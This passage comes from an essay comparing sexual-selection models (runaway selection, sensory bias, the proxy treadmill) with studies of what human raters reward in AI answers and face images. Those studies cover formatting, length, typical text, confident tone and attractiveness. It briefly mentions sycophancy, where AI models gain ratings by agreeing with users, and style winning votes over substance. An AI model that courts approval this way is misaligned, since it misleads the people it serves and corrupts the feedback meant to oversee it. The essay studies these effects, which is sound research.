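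Mate choice isn't essential to the mathematics. *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition* derives a similar line and instability for signals that males use to intimidate rivals, with the threat of a fight replacing the female's choice.

### Two cases with numbers

Suppose the best tail length for survival is 20 cm and the average male starts there. Let G be 4 cm², ν² be 50 cm² and ω² be 200 cm², so that α is 0.25. Females on average prefer tails 2 cm longer than the current average.

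In the first case, B is zero and the preference stays at 2 cm. The force of selection starts at 2/50, or 0.04, so the average tail grows by 0.08 cm in the first generation. As tails lengthen, more long-tailed males die, and the two terms of β become equal when the average tail is 2/0.25 = 8 cm past the optimum, at 28 cm. The remaining distance to that length shrinks by 1% per generation, so the average tail levels off at 28 cm.

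Suppose instead that B is 2 cm², so that B/G is 0.5, twice the slope of the line. The tail again grows by 0.08 cm in the first generation, but the preference grows by 0.04 cm. A rise of 0.02 cm would have balanced the longer tail, so the excess preference grows from 2 to 2.02 cm. It keeps growing by 1% per generation.

| B (cm²) | B/G | Average tail after 100 generations | After 200 generations | Final length |
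|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25.1 cm | 26.9 cm | 28 cm |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 26.0 cm | 29.3 cm | 33.3 cm |
| 2 | 0.5 | 33.6 cm | 70.5 cm | None |

The commenter who asked Kidd why sexual selection would not settle on a compromise was in effect describing the case B = 0, where the tail settles 8 cm past the survival optimum. With B at 0.4 the tail also settles, but 13 cm past the optimum, because the preference rises a little as the tail lengthens.

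A real bird population could not follow the last row for long. By generation 200, a male with an average tail would be about 0.2% as likely to survive as a male with a 20 cm tail. Lande and Arnold suggest that runaway selection may stop because survival falls more steeply at the extremes than in their bell-shaped curve, or because females with extreme preferences can't find a suitable mate. The population could also die out.

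A fixed preference can be nearly as harmful as runaway selection. If females in the first case preferred tails 10 cm above the average, B could still be zero, but the tail would settle at 60 cm, where an average male has about 2% of the survival chances of a male at the optimum. Without runaway selection, the trait is guaranteed to stop changing, but it may stop at a very harmful value. AI training with a fixed reward model carries the same risk, even if nothing in the training works like B.

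The preference must also be fixed for the tail to stop evolving at the point the model predicts. *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations* models females whose preferences respond to their social environment. Such flexible preferences can start a runaway process without a genetic correlation between preference and trait, because the males a female encounters directly change her preference.

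### Is runaway selection likely in nature?

Lande assumed that a female can survey every male in the population, but real females see far fewer. Roff and Fairbairn (2014), in *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, collected estimates for 20 species and found that females inspect 4.5 males on average before choosing. Peahens inspect about three. Roff and Fairbairn then simulated populations of 10,000 animals, with 100 genes for the trait and 100 for the preference, and let each female sample at most 5, 20 or 100 males.

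With absolute preferences, Lande's condition predicted no runaway selection, and none occurred. With relative preferences and a trait that did not reduce survival, it predicted runaway selection every time, and the average trait moved about 167 standard deviations. The condition was less accurate when preferences were relative and the trait reduced survival. Runaway selection never occurred when females sampled up to five males, although the condition sometimes predicted it. It always occurred when females sampled up to 20 or 100 males, although the condition predicted it in only 15% of cases. Roff and Fairbairn stopped those simulations when fewer than 1% of males survived.

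In the simulations that ended this way, the average preference had hardly changed and was still for a trait roughly the same amount above the average. This looks less like Fisher's process, in which trait and preference escalate together, than like the example of the 60 cm tail, in which a steady preference pushes the trait towards a balance point few males could survive to reach. The researchers say an infinitely large population might eventually have stabilized.

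Their other main finding was that preference and trait are only weakly linked, with a genetic correlation usually below 0.2. B/G equals this correlation multiplied by the ratio of the preference's genetic standard deviation to the trait's. With a correlation of 0.2 and the α of 0.25 used above, relative preferences would need to vary 1.25 times as much as tails do before runaway selection began, and absolute preferences more than six times as much. This fits the more general analysis in *Runaway sexual selection when female preferences are directly selected* (Hall, Kirkpatrick and West, 2000), which found that absolute preferences lead to runaway selection only if females differ enormously in what they like, while open-ended preferences are particularly prone to it.

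Mead and Arnold compared some twenty models descended from Lande's and found that each could produce both stable and runaway outcomes, including the models in which ornaments indicate good genes. When choosing lowers the female's own survival or reproduction, the line of balance points usually shrinks to a single point. They think stable outcomes are probably more common in nature, because runaway selection needs more extreme genetic values. Researchers had by then estimated B in a handful of animals, including guppies, sticklebacks and crickets, but had hardly measured several other quantities in the models.

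Even the stable version explains why closely related species often differ most in the ornaments of adult males, which puzzled Darwin. Because a population can settle at any point on the line, two populations that chance has pushed in different directions can end up with different tail lengths and keep them. The ornament is then almost no guide to what is good for the birds, even without a runaway. Lande and Arnold conclude that the model refutes the common idea that preferences always evolve to secure the best genes for the offspring, though they accept that preferences may often be useful.

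### Preferences learned from other people's success

People also learn preferences by watching one another. Nakahashi (2017), in *Cultural sexual selection in monogamous human populations*, models a population in which each generation learns what to find attractive by seeing who found a partner and who didn't. Each member of one sex (a chooser) courts one member of the other (a displayer). A displayer with several suitors accepts one at random, and a displayer with none stays single for the season.

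Three quantities matter most. The number of choosers per displayer is r. The strictness of choice is s, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when choosers tolerate only small departures from their ideal compared with how much displayers vary. The third is the weight b in the rule by which the next choosers form their ideal:

ideal = b × (average trait of the mated) + (1 − b) × (average trait of the unmated)

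When b = 1, people adopt the average trait of those who found partners as their ideal. When b is above 1, the unmated have negative weight, so the ideal lies beyond that average, farther from the unmated.

Suppose that r is 3, s is 0.8, and choosers currently prefer necks 1 cm longer than average. Only 5% of displayers attract nobody, so the mated are almost typical. By Nakahashi's formulas, their necks are only 0.13 cm longer than the overall average, while those of the unmated are 2.4 cm shorter. If the next generation only copies the mated, its ideal falls to 0.13 cm above average, and the preference for long necks weakens. If it also avoids the look of the unmated, with b = 1.5, its ideal rises to 1.39 cm above average, so the preference strengthens without any genetic change.

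The tipping point is where the new ideal is as far from the average as the old one. In general it lies at

b = (1 + sr) / (s(R + r)), where R = re^(−r) / (1 − e^(−r))

which is about 1.35 for these values. Above it, exaggeration takes off whatever the displayers do.

Displayers also form an ideal for themselves, with a weight of their own, and try to match it as far as effort and anatomy allow. Nakahashi proves that if both sexes' ideals lie between the average trait and the average trait of the mated, the population always returns to the plain trait, which is the easiest to have. This stability is stricter than in Lande's model, where a population can rest anywhere on a line. The result also holds if the trait is genetic and the preference is cultural, or the reverse.

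Exaggeration can also begin when b is small, which may happen if some choosers court unpopular people to avoid competition. The trait and the preference can then swing back and forth in widening cycles. Nakahashi suggests that something similar happens in fashion.

The model could explain bound feet and neck rings. People tend to weigh bad examples more heavily than good ones, so a strong aversion to the traits of the unmated is believable. Nakahashi adds that r is larger when men court several women each, and that a larger r makes instability more likely in most cases, which might be why these customs applied to women. But the argument is purely theoretical, and applying it to China would require estimating b and allowing for the parents' role.

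### Mate-choice copying and prestige

Mate-choice copying means becoming more interested in a potential partner after seeing someone else choose them. Place, Todd and colleagues reported in 2010 that people do this after watching real choices, and Nakahashi cites their work as one reason to let popular traits shape preferences. Copying can save effort when the first chooser knows something the second doesn't. But if the first chooser was guessing, the second repeats the guess, and the chosen person's popularity is no longer independent evidence of quality.

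The neck example suggests that copying can determine which traits are popular without pushing them to extremes. People who copy successful pairs and ignore everyone else have b = 1, which is well inside the stable range.

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson described a cultural process closer to Fisher's in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). They argued that people often can't tell which habits make someone successful, so they pick a person who shows some mark of success and imitate much of what that person does. This shortcut usually works well. It goes wrong when learners copy both the mark and the admiration for it. The people who display the mark most then attract the most imitators, who come to admire it even more. One of their examples comes from the Micronesian island of Pohnpei, where men gained standing by bringing enormous yams to feasts.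 A big yam presumably once indicated a skilled farmer, but growing prize yams became a competition of its own.

Imitation has the same role in Boyd and Richerson's model as B has in Lande's. Because people acquire the taste and the trait from the same admired person, the two become correlated, and whatever spreads one also spreads the other. In Nakahashi's model this can't happen through learning, since people can't see each other's preferences and each generation has to work out its own from who is mated and who is single. His model therefore needs an active aversion to the unmated, instead of the joint copying that is enough in Boyd and Richerson's.

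### Preferences that were there first

In the models so far, a preference changes because of mating or because individuals watch others mate. A sensory bias, however, exists before the trait it favours. An animal's senses evolved to find food, avoid danger or navigate, and they respond more strongly to some stimuli than to others. A male who happens to produce a stimulus that gets a strong response will attract attention, whether or not he is a good mate.

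The sea lamprey, an eel-like fish, is an example. According to *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice*, lamprey larvae release a chemical that originally guided migrating lampreys and had nothing to do with sex. Males came to produce it too, and it attracted females. Selection then favoured males who made more, and their livers now increase production by up to 8,000 times. The females' response has also changed in a way that helps them avoid confusing larvae with males.

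In Lande's terms, a sensory bias is roughly the case B = 0. The animal's other needs set the initial preference, which can persist even if it brings no benefit in mating, because the animal still needs the sense for its original purpose. The trait should therefore move towards whatever stimulates the sense most, until its disadvantages stop it. The theory also predicts that related species that never evolved the trait will already respond to it. Two explanations of human beauty mentioned earlier rely on sensory bias. Li suggests that average faces please people because they are easy to process, and Haufe raises the possibility that people like symmetry in objects generally.

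### The proxy treadmill

A cue that began as good evidence can also lose its value because displayers learn or evolve to fake it. McCoy and Haig call the result the proxy treadmill and compare it to school exams. When much depends on a test, teachers prepare pupils for it, and scores rise though the pupils read no better.

They illustrate it with an imaginary bird whose red feathers depend on a healthy metabolism. Females who prefer red males do well at first. Then some males evolve a feather structure that makes the same pigment look 25% redder, and these males attract more females without being any healthier. Once the new structure has spread, females can demand 25% more redness, which makes the cue informative again for a while. Or they can add a second test, such as a vigorous dance.

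McCoy and Haig argue that a female who alone stopped preferring red males would be at a disadvantage, because any dull sons she had would be unattractive to all the females who still prefer red. So the preference survives as what they call "aesthetic residue", and ornaments accumulate. They compare this to Princeton University, which began to limit high grades in 2004 and gave up in 2014 after no comparable university had followed. Its students had to compete for jobs against applicants whose grades were still inflated.

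The long-tailed dance fly shows how a cue can become unreliable. Females compete for males, who bring them protein-rich food in exchange for mating. Males prefer females with swollen abdomens, and in a related species a large abdomen indicates well-developed eggs. But before joining the mating swarm, female long-tailed dance flies swallow air, inflate pouches along the abdomen and wrap their legs around it. This makes them look much larger, and a male can't tell how developed their eggs are.

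Male nursery web spiders offer females a parcel wrapped in silk, which may contain nutritious prey or something inedible. McCoy and Haig report research in which males offered worthless gifts in 58% of field trials and 85% of laboratory trials. The males that cheated were not in poor condition, and they gained weight. Silk may once have indicated a good provider, but these males used more of it on worthless gifts, which hid the contents and kept the female busy for longer while they mated.

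These examples support the first half of the theory better than the second. They show displayers exaggerating a cue until it loses much of its value, but not choosers adding a new test while an old preference lingers. Showing that would require a record of how the preferences changed over time. Comparing two living species of fly gives only a hint of that history, and McCoy and Haig admit that it is hard to reconstruct. They also accept that many signals remain reliable, especially those tied to a physical process that is hard to fake.

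In Lande's model, the argument about unattractive sons holds only while showy males are ahead overall, for instance while an easy new way of looking red is spreading. At a balance point, β is zero, so showy sons gain in mates what they lose in survival. A female who ignores the ornament can then expect as many grandchildren as any other. Old preferences may still persist at a balance point because nothing selects against them.

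### The models compared

| Model | What it requires | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference (B = 0) | A heritable trait and a preference that doesn't respond to it | The trait moves to one balance point and stops, possibly at great cost |
| Weak genetic link (B/G < α + ε) | Heritable trait and preference; no effect of choice on the number of offspring | The trait stops somewhere on a line, and related populations stop at different places |
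| Runaway selection (B/G > α + ε) | The same, with a stronger link or preferences that vary more than the trait | Trait and preference accelerate until costs stop them or the population dies out |
| Preferences learned from others' success | Strong avoidance of the unmated (b above about 1.35 when r = 3 and s = 0.8), or strong tolerance of them | Exaggeration or widening cycles; otherwise a return to the plain trait |
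| Mate-choice copying | Choosers who can see one another's choices | Popularity feeds on itself, without necessarily making the trait more extreme |
| Runaway prestige | Learners who take both a mark of success and the admiration for it from the same people | The mark grows until it no longer indicates success |
| Sensory bias | A sense that evolved for some other purpose | The trait moves towards the strongest stimulus, and the preference is older than the trait |
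| Proxy treadmill | Displayers who gain by looking better than they are, and a cue they can exaggerate | The cue loses information, choosers add tests, and old cues linger |

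## What do people reward when they rate AI answers?

When people compare two AI answers, they tend to choose the one with more bold text, more words and a more varied vocabulary. These preferences are modest, and researchers can't yet tell how much of them is a mistake. In Brunswik's terms, votes show how much raters use a cue. Testing whether the cue is also valid is much harder, because it requires measuring the substance of the answers independently.

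### Votes in a French arena

An arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. The French government opened one called Compar:IA to the public in October 2024. Users can continue the conversation before voting, and they learn the models' names only afterwards. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,113 French-language votes from Compar:IA, covering 116 models. The analysis left out ties and counted only the text the user could see when voting.

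The main difficulty is that models differ in ability as well as style. If a strong model happens to use a lot of bold text, bold answers will often win even if no voter cares about bold. The researchers therefore extended the Bradley–Terry formula, giving each model a score and each feature of style a weight:

P(A beats B) = σ(score of A's model − score of B's model + sum over features of weight × (amount in A − amount in B))

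The model scores account for whatever makes a model win in general, so the weights depend on the remaining differences, such as when a model used more bold text than usual. If the formula ignores which model wrote each answer, one standard deviation more bold text goes with 29.1% higher odds of winning. With the model scores included, the increase is 11.0%. For average sentence length, the increase drops from 23.7% to 2.3%, so long sentences seem to win mainly because popular models write them.

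Stylistic features also tend to occur together. A long answer usually has more lists and bold text than a short one, so the estimated effect of each feature depends on which others the formula includes.

| One standard deviation more of | Change in odds, feature alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
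| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (could be chance) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (could be chance) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

All the figures in the table adjust for which models wrote the answers, and the last column uses the 127,092 votes for which every measurement was available. An 11% rise in the odds is small. In an otherwise even contest, the answer with more bold text would win 52.6% of the time instead of 50%. Even with every feature included, the formula picked the winner in only 64.2% of the votes used to fit it.

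Vocabulary variety is the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it hardly depends on answer length. Its advantage persisted when the researchers removed common function words, and when they removed capitalised words as a rough way to exclude names. Vocabulary variety may still reflect technical terms and relevant detail, in which case it partly measures substance.

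Length was more strongly linked to winning among short answers. Among answers shorter than the median of 691 tokens, one standard deviation more length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. An extra paragraph is probably more useful in a very short answer than in a long one, although a simple liking for length might also fade as answers grow.

Bold text was less of an advantage when the user had exchanged several messages with the models before voting. It was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning in single-question conversations and 3.1% in longer ones, while the advantage for vocabulary variety fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%. Perhaps people rely less on appearance once they have seen how a model handles a follow-up question. But users decide whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

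These modest preferences can still change a ranking substantially. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for all the features, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and OpenAI's more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. The arena's public leaderboard has its own optional adjustment for length and formatting. On 27 July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. The ratings before and after Zilinskas and colleagues' full adjustment still correlated at 0.931. Many models have similar ratings, so a small change in rating can move a model many places.

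### Style as a sign of quality

Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether the adjusted rankings reflect capability better than the raw one by comparing them all with seven capability benchmarks that don't use arena votes. The broadest was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which included 38 of the models. Its correlation with the raw ranking was 0.717. Adjusting for formatting lowered this to 0.703, and adjusting for all the features lowered it to 0.635.

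The formatting-adjusted ranking agreed slightly less with each of the seven benchmarks than the raw ranking did, although each difference could be due to chance. If bold text and headings were only distractions, removing their influence should have brought the ranking closer to the benchmarks. Formatting may therefore be partly a sign of a good answer. Models that used more formatting were also more popular (r = 0.60), but this could be because formatting wins undeserved votes or because good models format more.

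The comparison is limited because most of these benchmarks test science, mathematics or programming, while Compar:IA's users also ask about cooking, law and their careers. A model that is excellent at research mathematics may be no better than others at explaining a rental contract. The index also didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, which both moved a long way on the public leaderboard. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the raw ranking measures quality, though it is a good reason not to assume that an adjusted ranking does.

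Formatting may also help the reader directly. The researchers cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar pointers in teaching materials helped people remember and apply the material. If the bold heading helps someone find the leap-year rule, it makes the answer more useful, and usefulness is part of substance. A randomised experiment that varied the formatting but kept the words the same would show whether bold text wins votes. Deciding whether raters should favour it would also require testing how well readers understood the answer.

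Voters may respond to things that none of these features measure. *compar:IA* (2026), the platform team's description of the arena, mentions that a fast response may seem more fluent or reliable than a slow one, and that the opening of an answer can influence the verdict too much.

### What raters say they want

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what people reward in AI answers with what they think they reward, which votes alone don't show. It uses data from PRISM, whose participants rated the importance of several qualities before they saw any answers. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers from 21 models. Participants scored up to four answers to each opening question from 1 to 100. On average, they rated the importance of helpfulness at 89.6 out of 100 and factual content at 88.7, while having answers reflect their own values came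 last at 54.2.

Chen and colleagues then computed twelve features from the text of each answer. Seven were meant to match qualities in the survey. They counted numbers and capitalised words for "factual and informative", for example, and cautious phrases for safety. The survey did not cover the other five, which included length, lists and headings, and refusal language.

Length had the strongest association with ratings. Among answers to the same question, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher, after controlling for the model and the answer's position on the screen. Relevance to the question was associated with 3.69 more points, lists and headings with 1.93 more, and refusals and disclaimers with 2.14 fewer. Model and position alone accounted for 19.5% of the variation in ratings. Adding the seven features that matched the survey raised this to 22.6%, and adding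 the other five instead raised it to 23.1%.

PRISM dates from late 2023, and its models could write only brief responses. The median answer was 57 words long, which may help explain why length mattered so much. Compar:IA's voters also rewarded extra length most when answers were short.

When the researchers measured qualities by text features, people who gave a quality high priority did not reward it more than other people did. But a count of capitalised words is a poor measure of factual content, and it was almost unrelated to how factual the participants thought an answer was. So the researchers tried two other measures. One combined all twelve features, weighted by how well they predicted participants' descriptions of the answers they chose. The other used no text features, only other participants' average opinion of the model on that quality.

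The result is the number of extra points a person gave for one standard deviation more of a quality if their priority for that quality was one standard deviation higher. With all three measures in the same analysis, the average was 0.00 points for the text features, 0.33 for the combination and 0.85 for other people's opinions. Participants who said they cared about facts favoured the models that others found factual.

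When the researchers matched each priority with the wrong quality, the average effect was −0.06 points, compared with 0.93 for the correct matches in the same kind of analysis, so the effect was not just due to some participants preferring good models more strongly. However, an average of many opinions is more reliable than a word count, which may explain part of the average opinion's advantage. The models' reputations for the seven qualities also correlated at 0.92 on average, so a reputation for facts was hard to distinguish from one for helpfulness.

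The survey didn't let raters state a priority for length, and some of them later expressed one in their own words, so it would be too harsh to conclude that raters don't know what they want. The researchers' text search found that 24% of participants asked for a longer answer at least once and 7% asked for a shorter one at least once, though it missed many indirect requests. People who asked for shorter answers rewarded length less, even when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. This difference was not apparent from their priorities among the seven surveyed qualities.

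A rater may also reward length without noticing. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, so someone who picked the longest answer could sincerely say it had the best facts. The analysis doesn't show whether the longer answers were more factual, because nobody had checked the facts independently.

### Stated and revealed preferences in dating

Psychologists have studied a similar gap in dating for about 25 years. In a speed-dating study, people say what they want in a partner and then talk briefly to a series of strangers. In *ideal partner preference faqs*, the psychologist Paul Eastwick answers the complaint that these studies are artificial by arguing that people ordinarily get acquainted by looking for something in common. In studies of first attraction, including speed dating, stated ideals have usually not predicted whom people like. They have more often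 predicted satisfaction in studies of established couples.

Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, studied both situations with the same questions. The 10,358 participants, from 43 countries, rated how desirable 35 qualities were in an ideal partner. They then rated their partner, or the person they most wanted to be with if they were single, on those qualities and said how strongly they felt about that person.

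A simple comparison of people's ideals with their partners would be misleading, because nearly everyone wants a kind partner and is happier with one. Even a random stranger's list of ideals would predict a person's satisfaction fairly well. After correcting for this, the researchers found that the match between ideals and partner across all 35 qualities predicted romantic feelings with a standardised effect of 0.19. The effect fell to 0.11 when they also accounted for how well the partner fitted the typical person's ideal.

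They also tested whether each quality mattered more to people who particularly wanted it, for example whether a partner's sense of humour mattered more to someone who wanted a funny partner. It did, but the average effect across qualities was only 0.04.

*Contrasting Computational Models of Mate Preference Integration Across 45 Countries* uses data from 14,487 people and gives a more favourable account of stated ideals. More desirable people set higher standards and ended up with partners who better met their preferences. The analysis combined preferences into a single distance between the ideal and the actual partner. Eastwick and colleagues object that such distances mix personal taste with what everybody likes, so the two results don't directly conflict.

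People were also wrong about particular qualities. Men and especially women thought attractiveness mattered less to them than it did. Men underestimated how much a partner's earning potential mattered to them, and women overestimated it. According to HSE University in Russia, which took part in the project, men ranked ambition, financial security and a good job about four places too low in their ideals, and women about four places too high.

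Chen and colleagues applied essentially the same test of individual qualities to AI answers, and the effects are about the same size. Their figures imply that a PRISM participant's scores for answers to the same question had a standard deviation of roughly 24 points, so an effect of 0.93 points is about 0.04 of a standard deviation, the same as in the dating study. The exact match is partly coincidence, because people in the dating study rated their own partners' qualities, whereas the PRISM measure relied on other participants' opinions. But in both cases, a stated priority has a real and very small connection with what a person rewards.

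The gaps are less alike when it comes to appearance. The dating survey asked about attractiveness, and people underestimated how much it mattered to them. The PRISM survey didn't ask about length or formatting, so we don't know whether raters would have underestimated those too. One reason to expect they would is that some preferences are harder to put into words than others. *Relational Consensus and Gendered Differentiation*, a study of Chinese university students, argues that responsibility in a partner is easy to name in advance, while attraction may depend on a particular person's voice or manner. Similarly, raters can ask for factual answers more easily than they can specify the right amount of bold text.

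People with partners may also change their ideals to fit the partner they have. Eastwick and colleagues checked this by recruiting people who stated their ideals while single and started a relationship within a few months. The effects were about as large in this group, so people probably weren't just adjusting their ideals afterwards. Raters have less reason to adjust theirs, since they can forget an answer once they have scored it, but participants in Wu's experiment readily defended answers they hadn't chosen.

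### Typical text

Raters also seem to prefer text that is typical, in the sense that a language model finds it easy to predict. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, express this by splitting the reward for an answer into two parts and a noise term:

reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability of the text) + noise

The probability comes from a base model, which has been trained to predict a large body of text but not yet trained on ratings. If α is positive, raters tend to prefer the more predictable of two equally useful answers.

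To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues needed answers that were equally good in other respects. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people score correctness and overall helpfulness separately, and found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score. *Verbalized Sampling* reports α = 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to people liking what is easy to process, which is also how Li explains the appeal of average faces.

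However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research in which more random word choices made a model's text less coherent without making it much more novel. So some of the preference for typical text is probably a reasonable dislike of muddled writing. Matching the pairs for clarity as well as correctness would give a better estimate of how much of the preference remains.

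People like both predictable text and a varied vocabulary. The two are compatible, because a clear paragraph about income tax can use many different words and still put each one where a reader expects it. Measuring both in the same set of votes would show whether the two preferences ever conflict.

### Agreement and a confident tone

People appear to prefer answers that agree with them, which encourages what AI researchers call sycophancy. Chen and colleagues cite research by Sharma and others that found this preference, and *compar:IA* lists it among the well-documented biases in preference data. The direct evidence is mostly from 2023 and 2024, so it concerns models that people no longer use much.

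PRISM also contains indirect evidence. After each conversation, participants rated how much each of the seven qualities had mattered in their choice. For six qualities, the average rating was lower than the importance participants had stated in advance. The exception was "reflects my values or cultural perspectives", which rose from 54.2 to 67.0. People may care more about agreement than they expect to. However, about 61% of the conversations were on values or controversial subjects, where agreement is especially likely to matter, and the average excluded people who marked the question as not applicable.

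In the same data, however, when participants compared two answers from the same model later in a conversation, they didn't favour the one whose text was more similar to their description of themselves. Text similarity is a crude measure of agreement, since an answer that argues against vegetarianism can still be similar to a vegetarian's self-description.

A confident tone may mislead raters about facts. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) proposed that people are more likely to believe a statement when it is made confidently, and that complex language makes a writer seem more knowledgeable. Chen and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. This is the clearest case in this section of a surface feature misleading raters about substance, because someone can check the facts.

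In PRISM, phrases that express caution made almost no difference to an answer's score (0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.16), which suggests that raters don't generally dislike hedging. Refusals and disclaimers did lower scores, but an answer that refuses to help deserves a low score for other reasons. Raters may therefore tolerate an explicit caveat and still trust a confident tone too much. Experiments that change only the tone of current models' answers would be more informative than further analysis of old ratings.

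### Ratings with no settled preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings don't record anything the rater prefers, although all of the above assumes they do. They start from work by the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that on several political issues people gave almost unrelated answers when interviewers repeated a question months later. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes and think people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

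In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which one person gave the same answer to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on different occasions. One participant scored a routine greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because the content gave no plausible basis for a preference. They classed another 14 as preferences formed on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

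The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of a set the researchers selected for inconsistency, so they don't imply that 57% of all ratings are meaningless. The greeting's scores may also have varied because PRISM showed several answers together. A participant might reasonably score the same greeting lower when the answers beside it were better.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, is harder to explain in this way. Its participants rated how harmful requests to an AI would be. One gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to essentially the same request in different words. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

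With enough raters, the answers of people who have no real preference cancel out, but only if those people choose at random. Suppose 100 people compare the two leap-year answers, and 70 of them have a real preference, with 42 favouring the plain, correct one. If the other 30 choose at random, the plain answer gets 15 more votes and wins by 57 to 43. If they instead pick the answer with the bold heading four times out of five, the plain answer gets only 6 more and loses by 48 to 52. People who construct a preference from whatever stands out are likely to behave in the second way.

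Ghafouri and colleagues found that, in PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. They leave open whether removing such raters would produce a better reward model.

If every comparison were either completely settled or a coin toss, about 36% would have to be settled to produce the 68% consistency in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. This is only a rough guide because the test was small and real preferences also come in intermediate strengths.

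Disagreement between people is poor evidence that any of them lacks a preference. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), agreement between single raters of text was only 0.241, where 1 is perfect. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven trained readers compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories, and their agreement was 0.070, where 0 is chance level. Yet one reader chose the story from the newer "reasoning" model 80% of the time, and another did so only 36.7% of the time. After checking the quality of the ratings, the researchers concluded that the readers mostly differed in taste.

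Chen and colleagues likewise found stable differences in how much people reward length. On their scale, the average weight on length was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of raters would prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar answers. These raters are nearly impossible to identify from a few ratings. The typical participant had six conversations, and weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations correlated at only 0.02 with those from the other half. The researchers found similarly low correlations even when they simulated raters who all had stable tastes.

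## What happens when raters judge AI pictures of faces?

When people compare AI pictures of faces, they tend to rank the more attractive face higher, even if the instructions ask only about image quality. These judgments are closer to mate choice than any comparison of text, because raters are responding to a cue that people also use to choose partners. Youth in a woman's face predicts her remaining fertility, but a generated face has no fertility, health or future children for these cues to predict. Attractiveness is therefore a surface feature unless the prompt asks for an attractive person.

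### Photographs passed off as AI images

The most direct evidence comes from *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026). The researchers analysed answers from 47 people recruited online, who each ranked 20 sets of four faces. Participants were told that every face was AI-generated, but only half came from an image generator. The rest were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Participants then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

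The deception let the researchers separate attractiveness from image quality. Attractive generated faces might also have had fewer misshapen eyes and teeth, in which case raters who favoured them would have been right about quality. Real photographs don't have such faults, so the researchers looked only at the two photographs in each set and compared the attractiveness of the one a participant ranked higher with that of the other. Participants tended to favour the face they found more attractive under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic one (p = 0.0006). Trustworthy-looking faces also tended to rank higher, though the evidence was weaker, and familiarity made no significant difference.

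The bias was stronger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028). That result is less secure because the test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would roughly double the p-value, to just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Asking about fidelity probably weakens the bias toward attractive faces, but it clearly doesn't remove it.

Two features of the design could have exaggerated the bias. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choices, much as people in Wu's experiment defended answers they had never chosen. Having a separate group rate attractiveness would avoid this. The more attractive of two celebrity portraits may also be the better photograph, with more flattering lighting. None of the photographs was labeled "blurry" in the collection, but they could still have differed in quality in other ways.

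### A simulated leaderboard

Image arenas work like Compar:IA, except that users vote on pictures. Many rank the generators by Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every competitor starts with the same rating R, and before each match the two ratings give A's expected result:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, A's rating changes by K × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, with ratings updated after each match. Mannering and colleagues started both sides at 1,500 and set K to 64, so the winner of the first match gained 32 points and the loser lost 32.

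The researchers used their participants' rankings to set up matches between less attractive photographs (average attractiveness rating 34.1) and more attractive AI faces (67.9). Over 10,000 simulations, each with the matches in a different random order, the AI faces finished about 124 points ahead on average, which corresponds to winning 67% of matches. When the researchers instead matched more attractive photographs (63.5) against less attractive AI faces (53.7), the photographs led by only 12 points.

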